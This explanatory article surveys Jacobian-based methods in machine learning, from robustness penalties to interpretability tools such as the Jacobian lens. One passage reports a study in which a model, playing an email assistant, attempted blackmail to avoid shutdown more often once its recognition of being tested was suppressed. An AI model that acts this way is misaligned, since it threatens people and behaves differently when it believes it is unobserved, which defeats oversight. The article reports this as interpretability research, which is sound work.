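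The best prediction for a given input is the average label, s + ρn, so its derivative with respect to n is ρ. By the chain rule, this derivative is the decoder's gradient times the encoder's response to n. The decoder's gradient has length at most L, so the encoder's response has length at least ρ/L. The squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian is therefore at least ρ²/L². To first order, input noise of variance σ² moves the representation by an average squared distance of at least σ²ρ²/L².

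For ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, the squared norm is at least 0.25. A predictor that ignored n would have an extra squared error of exactly ρ², which is also 0.25 here. In the training data, n is evidence about the label, and it counts as a nuisance only because someone expects that relationship not to hold when the model is used. The proof does not apply if n is related to the label only through s, because the best predictor then does not depend on n.

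A penalty on every direction doesn't solve this problem. If the model is a·s + b·n, the Frobenius penalty is λ(a² + b²), and the penalised loss is lowest at a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = ρ/(1 + λ). The model becomes less sensitive to both variables, but the ratio b/a is still ρ. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 1, b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the squared error rises by 0.3125. A penalty on n alone gives the same b but raises the error by 0.0625, a fifth as much.

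The penalty's effect also depends on each input's variance. If an input has variance V instead of 1, the uniform penalty multiplies its coefficient by V/(V + λ). For λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.91 when V is 1 and 0.09 when V is 0.01. A uniform penalty can therefore suppress a nuisance that varies little in the data while mostly preserving a signal that varies a lot. If the signal varies little and the nuisance varies a lot, the penalty suppresses the signal instead, much as a contractive autoencoder discards directions of low variance.

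### A smaller norm but a worse class layout

Rajput also trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Noise matching penalises differences between the encoder's representations of an image and a noisy copy, so for small noise it approximates a Frobenius penalty on the encoder's Jacobian. Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the predictions along a locally chosen adversarial direction. The layout score is the average distance between representations of images in the same class, divided by the average distance between the centres of different classes, so a lower score means tighter classes. The table also gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the final layer's features, without and with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

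| Training | Encoder's Jacobian norm | Layout score | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.58 | 1.093 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 1.353 | 67.3 | 63.8 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 78.8 | 67.6 |
| Noisy copies without matching | 13.09 | 1.074 | 78.7 | 73.7 |
| Noise matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 79.6 | 72.9 |

Adversarial training gave the smallest Jacobian norm but the worst layout score. Both figures are averages over three runs, while the other results come from one run each. Noise matching gave the best layout score, but training on noisy copies without the matching term produced almost all of the same gain in accuracy. The layout score is also a poor guide to accuracy, because virtual adversarial training had a worse score than ordinary training but was about ten points more accurate.

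Hidden activations have no natural scale, so these norms are hard to compare. If we divide the ordinary encoder's output by 11.6 and multiply it by 11.6 at the start of the decoder, every prediction stays the same, but the encoder's norm falls from 34.58 to 2.98. The layout score doesn't change, because all distances shrink by the same factor. The decoder's limit L becomes 11.6 times as large, so the lower bound in Rajput's proof falls along with the norm.

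One therefore also needs to know L to tell whether a smaller norm reflects more than rescaling. Rajput found that L was about 1.40 for both ordinary training and noise matching, which suggests that rescaling does not explain the difference between them. He reports no L for adversarial training, so part of the fall to 2.99 may come from rescaling. Scarvelis and Solomon's penalty counters rescaling by including both parts of the network, because shrinking the first part's output forces the second part to become more sensitive.

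Rajput argues that the layout is poor because adversarial training suppresses sensitivity in the direction of the attack and leaves it in others. This is possible, but the theory doesn't predict how the distances between clean images should change. The supporting argument also contains an error. Rajput divides the total squared sensitivity by the squared sensitivity along the attack, and states that adversarial training drives this ratio towards 1, but suppressing sensitivity along the attack raises the ratio. If the total is 10 and only 0.1 of it lies along the attack, the ratio is already 100, and reducing the 0.1 makes it larger.

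Noise matching gave little protection against larger attacks. Without an attack, the noise-matched network was 11 points more accurate than the one trained ordinarily. When a single-step attack changed each pixel by up to 1/255, the noise-matched network was right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.3 percent for the other. At 4/255, the figures were 45.3 and 44.5 percent. Rajput did not complete a comparison with an explicit Jacobian penalty.

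### Are the gradients easier to read?

An ordinary classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels often looks like noise when displayed as an image. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing Their Input Gradients*, found that penalising input gradients made these images easier to interpret. People also found these networks' mistakes on adversarially changed inputs more reasonable than those of other networks.

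Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measured how well the gradient aligns with the image by dividing the absolute value of their dot product by the gradient's length. For a linear score w · x, this is |w · x|/‖w‖, the distance from x to the class boundary. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient that aligns better with its inputs, but the relationship is weaker in neural networks.

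In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute readable gradients to robustness off the data, meaning that the network responds much less to changes that lead away from realistic images than to changes between them. The gradient of such a network must point mostly along realistic changes. The variance calculation above shows how a uniform penalty can produce this. Suppose a label depends equally on two inputs with variances 1 and 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the penalty changes the gradient from (1, 1) to about (0.91, 0.09), so it points mainly along the direction in which the data vary most. Srinivas and colleagues also found that too much robustness reduces both accuracy and the gradients' resemblance to real images.

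A gradient can look sensible and still be a poor guide to what determines the true label. In the setting of Walker and colleagues' proof, each row of the best Jacobian at a training image x is a multiple of x, so the gradient looks like the image itself. Suppose a network without biases must give the input (3, 4) a score of 25. The shortest gradient that does so is (3, 4), with length 5. A gradient that uses only the first input, (25/3, 0), has length 8.33. At this example, the penalty is smaller for (3, 4) even if the true label depends only on the first input. The gradient still correctly describes the network's response there.

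The gradient also fails to show what separates one class from another. For ten classes and the usual classification loss, Walker and colleagues find that the correct class's gradient is 3γx and every other class's is −γx/3, where x is the input image and γ is a positive number. For an image of a 3, the gradients for classes 3 and 8 are therefore the same picture with opposite signs and different strengths, and neither shows which strokes make the digit a 3 rather than an 8. Real networks only approach this limit, and on MNIST the alignment between gradients and images fell as Walker and colleagues used more data augmentation.

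A readable gradient may even have nothing to do with the decision, so we can't judge an explanation by its appearance. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 50‖x‖² to every logit adds 100x to every gradient, which makes the gradient for every class look like the input image. A Jacobian penalty would discourage this particular addition.

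A better test is to change a known cue, such as the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. If changing the square changes the prediction but the gradient shows only a clean outline of the digit, the gradient is readable but does not show the reason for the prediction.

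## What do Jacobians show inside language models?

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, because the vocabulary has nothing between one token and another. But the model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Embeddings can change by any amount, so researchers differentiate with respect to them, or with respect to the residual stream, which starts as the embeddings.

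Null directions are harder to interpret in text than in images. A small step away from a token's embedding usually ends at a vector that belongs to no token, so a null direction may not correspond to any change in the text. Replacing a word moves the embedding a long way, and saturation or curvature can then make the effect on the output very different from what the derivative predicts.

Some zeros in the Jacobian also follow from the architecture. When a model predicts the next token, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. A 100-token prompt has 10,000 pairs of input and output positions. In 4,950 of them, the input comes after the output, so those entries of the Jacobian are zero whatever the weights are.

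### Which words influence the next one?

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how strongly each token in a prompt influences the prediction of the next one. Let y be the vector at the end of the network, which the model multiplies by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian Jt contains the derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The token's influence is

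‖vᵀJt‖,

where v is a chosen direction in the space of y. If v has length 1, this is the furthest that a unit change in the embedding can move y along v, to first order. A single backward pass from v · y gives the score of every token in the prompt. In one example, this pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for running the model.

The choice of v determines what the score measures. Semantic Scope uses the row of W for a chosen token, so it measures the sensitivity of that token's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of y, because lengthening y multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the prediction more confident. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole set of probabilities.

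Fisher Scope needs a detour through second derivatives. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, is zero when the prompt is unchanged and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the original prompt is therefore zero for every token. For a small change δ to the embedding, the divergence is about

½ δᵀJtᵀF Jtδ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

where p lists the probabilities. Fisher Scope takes v to be the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. If only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p and rows w1 and w2 in W, F is p(1 − p)(w1 − w2)(w1 − w2)ᵀ. The vector v then points along w1 − w2, and the score measures the sensitivity of the difference between two logits. The factor p(1 − p), which makes a confident model's probabilities look insensitive, drops out because v has length 1.

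Adding the same vector to every row of W changes Semantic Scope's scores but not the probabilities, a weakness it shares with all single logits. This does not change the other two scores.

In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, Semantic Scope traced a prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South". To test whether such scores identify the words a model relies on, Liu and colleagues zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used LAMBADA, whose passages end in a word that depends on distant context, and a set of German-to-English translations. The table shows three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset they tested. A more negative score means a larger fall.

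| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | Gemma 3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.71 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.72 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.68 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.86 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.77 | −1.20 |

The best Scope did significantly better than the best earlier method in 10 of the 12 combinations, and significantly worse only in the third column of the table. The gains are small compared with the gap between any of these methods and random choice, and comparing the best of three Scopes with the best of two earlier methods slightly favours the Scopes. More surprisingly, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did so well without being told which token was correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the words that move the whole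 prediction are also the ones the likely answers depend on.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because when several parts of the input give the same information, each can score low. High scores can also mislead. Language models often direct attention to the first few tokens whatever they are, and Liu and colleagues attribute the raised scores they found there to this pattern.

### Turning an activation into words

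One can also start from the middle of the network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector in the residual stream into a ranked list of tokens. Let hℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. For each layer, the researchers compute

Jℓ = average of ∂hfinal,t′ / ∂hℓ,t

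over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text like that used in pretraining. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they calculate

softmax(W norm(Jℓh)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the logits. The highest-ranked tokens are those that the activation tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model produce now or later. In practice, the researchers usually differentiated the output of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

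An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jℓ and multiplies the activation by W directly. This assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same things, which is roughly true only near the last layer. *J-Space* (2026) compares the two methods on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens.

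Reading "spider" with the lens does not prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues tested such readings by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which the model correctly answers with 8. Each token has a lens vector, its row in the matrix WJℓ. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the residual stream contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. If the two vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2). After the swap, the model answered 6.

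On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken middle step for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked best at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap simply put in the new answer, as could happen if the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector.

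The researchers also built a second vector for each middle step without using the lens, by averaging activations on prompts that imply that step. They split this vector into a part made from up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of 90 questions, even though that part held only 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they also held the lens part at its original value. The size of an activation along a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses that direction.

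Other experiments test whether the model uses what a reading contains. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in its readings whether it had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot an inserted French sentence. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers in the first two tasks but hardly affected the last two, and the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

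Conversely, a model can use information that does not appear in the lens readings at all. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the length of a line instead, the model did have numbers in its readings, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

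### What the average keeps and cancels

Positive and negative entries can cancel when Jacobians are averaged, as described earlier. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared single-prompt Jacobians with their average in each of four open language models. They found that the average could have quite different singular values from the individual Jacobians. The lens therefore does not describe the Jacobian for a typical prompt, and its usefulness needs another explanation.

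Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose one candidate in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. If the intermediate activations follow a normal distribution, Stein's lemma makes the average Jacobian equal to the matrix that least-squares regression would use to predict the final activations from the intermediate ones. For example, if h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the function h³ has an average slope and a regression slope of 3. If h is instead always very close to 1 or −1, each half of the time, the average slope is still about 3, but the regression slope is about 1.

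Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Comparison with the tuned lens, which fits a linear map from each layer to the model's prediction, also suggests that the two matrices differ in practice. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to show the final answer early and miss the steps before it. This doesn't directly test the regression account, however, because the tuned lens is trained to match next-token probabilities instead of activations.

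Ostrow and colleagues' own explanation holds for any distribution. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, where the lag is the number of tokens between the place where the activation changes and the place where one measures the effect. For a unit direction v, they write the length of Jℓv as the product of three numbers:

- Magnitude is the average length of Kv over all contexts and lags.
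- Lag coherence compares the response after averaging over lags with the magnitude. It is 1 if the response is the same at every later position and falls if responses cancel.
- Context coherence makes the same comparison for averaging over contexts.

The product is exact because each denominator cancels the previous numerator. The table shows it for four invented directions with one output, two contexts and two lags.

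| Direction | Responses in context 1 | Responses in context 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses between positions | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses between contexts | 10, 10 | −10, −10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active in one context only | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

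The second and third directions have ten times the effect of the first in every prompt, but they have no weight in the lens. The fourth appears in the lens because it matters in half of the prompts. If it mattered in only one prompt out of 1,000, its weight would be 0.01. A direction missing from the lens can therefore be one of the most important in a particular prompt.

This fits some of Gurnee and colleagues' results. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" was the top reading at several layers. Ostrow and colleagues point out that a topic kept active like this has a steady effect across positions, unlike the grammatical role of a single word. Their formula also doesn't involve the variance of the activations, so it is unsurprising that the lens vectors active at one time explain at most 10 percent of that variance beyond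 what random directions would.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences produced by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of states. They could raise or lower one of the three factors for each variable. For example, lag coherence was highest for a variable that stayed still, lower for one that moved a quarter turn per token, and lowest for one that moved half a turn. The lens ranked the variables in that order in every training run at one layer, and in all but one run at the other. The theory also roughly predicted how persistent one variable had to be to overtake another. When they varied context coherence, the ranking still matched the prediction, but the results were noisier. The variables also differed less in context coherence in the transformer than in the ideal solution to the task, because it was much higher for the least coherent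 variable and lower for the more coherent ones. They list as a limitation that they tested the theory only on such toy models.

We can recover some of what the average cancels. If we multiply the responses at successive lags by −1, 1, −1 and so on before averaging, the direction that reverses between positions gets a weight of 10 and the steady one gets 0. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses like this, each tuned to a different rate of change, and suggest that those tuned to faster changes might pick up syntax. A similar method can recover directions that reverse between contexts only if we know which contexts to group together.

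Yan and colleagues examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. In the models they studied, a small share of the pairs contributed most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs joined a position to itself or to one just after it, while others involved a few positions that affected, or responded to, many others. Using only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at finding the correct middle steps. Averaging over all positions thus adds considerable noise, as well as the cancellation that the theory describes.

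### How far can one trust a reading?

Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It has vectors only for concepts that a single token can express, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and it is unclear whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it. Some readings in later layers also make no sense. The researchers do not think watching the readings is enough to catch a misaligned model, since a well-practised behaviour might not involve these directions.

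Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he finds convincing evidence for a shared internal format for intermediate results, and he considers the lens a useful approximation to it. He expects the lens to miss things and produce many false positives, and would use it more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them.

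Nanda and two collaborators also repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to build the lens. The tests on translation and typing errors gave similar results, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because the model is less capable. In questions with a middle step, swapping that step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the vectors for pairs like France and Paris were linearly related. Whatever the reason, the result raises a concern that Gurnee and colleagues ruled out for their models by comparing layers, but that the evidence for Qwen does not rule out.

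Nanda is also cautious about experiments that remove a concept and then let the model write at length. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda objects that removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words, and that leaving out any mention of a test may by itself change what the model writes next. Banning the same words from the output without editing the activations would help separate the two explanations.

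### Directions that the next layer uses

The lens can't be used to list the internal directions a model ignores, because large effects with opposite signs can cancel in it. The average of JᵀJ, which extends the average gradient outer product to several outputs, avoids this by squaring the responses before averaging them. In the table of invented directions, the one that reverses between contexts would score 100 and the steady one would score 1.

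Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect unused directions with weights that can change freely. Suppose two hidden units, h1 and h2, always have equal values in the data. A later unit that computes 2h1 then gives the same results as one that computes h1 + h2, and we can add any multiple of (1, −1) to its weights without changing its output on the data. Weights that write to a direction later layers ignore can also change freely. ReLUs that are always active on the same inputs provide a third kind of freedom. They argue that these arbitrary differences in weights make a network look more complicated than its computation is, and that a good description should not depend on them.

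*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a method. For each layer, the method first discards directions along which the activations barely vary. It then uses the Jacobian from that layer to the next to find new axes, discards those that the next layer barely responds to, and scales the rest by their importance for later computation.

Both steps are necessary. Suppose the activations have variances of 4, 4 and 0 along three directions, and the next layer's average squared sensitivities to them are 1, 0 and 1. Principal component analysis, which considers only variance, would keep the first two directions, while using the Jacobian alone would keep the first and third. Only the first direction both varies and affects the next layer.

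In a small network trained on modular addition and in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method found more directions that mattered for the computation than principal component analysis did, and these directions had fewer connections between layers. In language models, it did not make the directions substantially easier to interpret or more sparsely connected, and the researchers concluded that the method does not yet work for these models. One plausible reason is that a layer can't have more axes than dimensions, while language models seem to represent many more concepts than that, with only a few active at a time.

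### Making the Jacobian itself sparse

Sparse autoencoders rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. The features at one layer can still depend on those at the layer before in complicated ways. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore train two dictionaries together, one for the input of a transformer's feedforward block and one for its output. They also penalize the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian from the first set of features to the second.

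The choice of penalty matters because of what it is for. Consider two ways of connecting a pair of input features to a pair of output features:

| Jacobian (rows) | Sum of squared entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2 | 2.83 |

The total sensitivity is the same in both, so the Frobenius penalty is also the same. The sum of absolute values is lower in the first, where each output feature depends on a single input feature. Penalizing this sum changes only the features that describe the language model. The model's weights stay fixed, so unlike the penalties in earlier sections, this one doesn't make the network ignore anything.

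The full Jacobian between two large dictionaries would be enormous, but only the active features matter for a given token. If 32 features are active on each side, only 1,024 entries of the Jacobian can be non-zero, whatever the size of the dictionaries. Because the feedforward block is simple, one can compute these entries directly by multiplying the relevant parts of the weight matrices and the slopes of the hidden units.

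Farnik and colleagues found that the penalty made the connections much sparser while preserving the language model's performance about as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders do. The connections were also sparser in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights, so the sparsity reflects something the models learned, not just the flexibility of the dictionaries. The block's computation was approximately linear when expressed in these features, which makes its derivatives a reasonable guide to larger changes. Without that linearity, an input change could have a large effect even where the Jacobian entry is near zero. The method doesn't cover attention, which carries information between words.

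### An exact linear form for one prompt

For a bias-free ReLU denoiser, the Jacobian times the input reproduces the output exactly. Transformers lack this property because their nonlinear parts are not piecewise linear, but *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) obtains a similar one by changing what the software differentiates. Each nonlinear operation has the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix or factor that depends on the input. For example, A(x) is sigmoid(x) for the smooth activation function x × sigmoid(x). In attention, A(x) contains the attention weights.

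Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every A(x) at the value it takes there, and then computes the Jacobian. This "detached" Jacobian gives one matrix Dt for each token, and the final vector y is

y = D1x1 + D2x2 + … + Dnxn,

where xt is the embedding of token t. An earlier presentation of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, describes the reconstruction as nearly exact and notes that it requires linear layers without biases. Golden demonstrates it for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

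The sum divides a prediction among the words of the prompt with nothing left over, which an ordinary gradient can't do. Most of the matrices' singular values are small, and the singular vectors for the large ones translate into related words. The same decomposition works for individual layers, so one can follow how these words change from layer to layer.

Many matrices turn a given input into a given output, so an exact reconstruction alone doesn't justify choosing one of them. Golden's matrix is a reasonable choice because it follows the model's own operations, with their values on that prompt.

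Freezing these values also removes part of the model's response to its input. Suppose attention selects one of two earlier words, whose values are 1 and 0, and the current word determines which. If the attention weights are frozen at 1 for the first word and 0 for the second, the output is 1 and the first word gets all the credit. The current word gets no credit through the attention weights, although changing it could change the output to 0.

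For this reason, we can't use the detached Jacobian to find which changes the model ignores. For example, the function x × sigmoid(x) has its minimum at about x = −1.28, so its true derivative there is zero and a very small step has no first-order effect on the output. Multiplying x by the frozen factor, about 0.22, gives the correct output of −0.28, but using that factor as the derivative would wrongly predict a first-order change.
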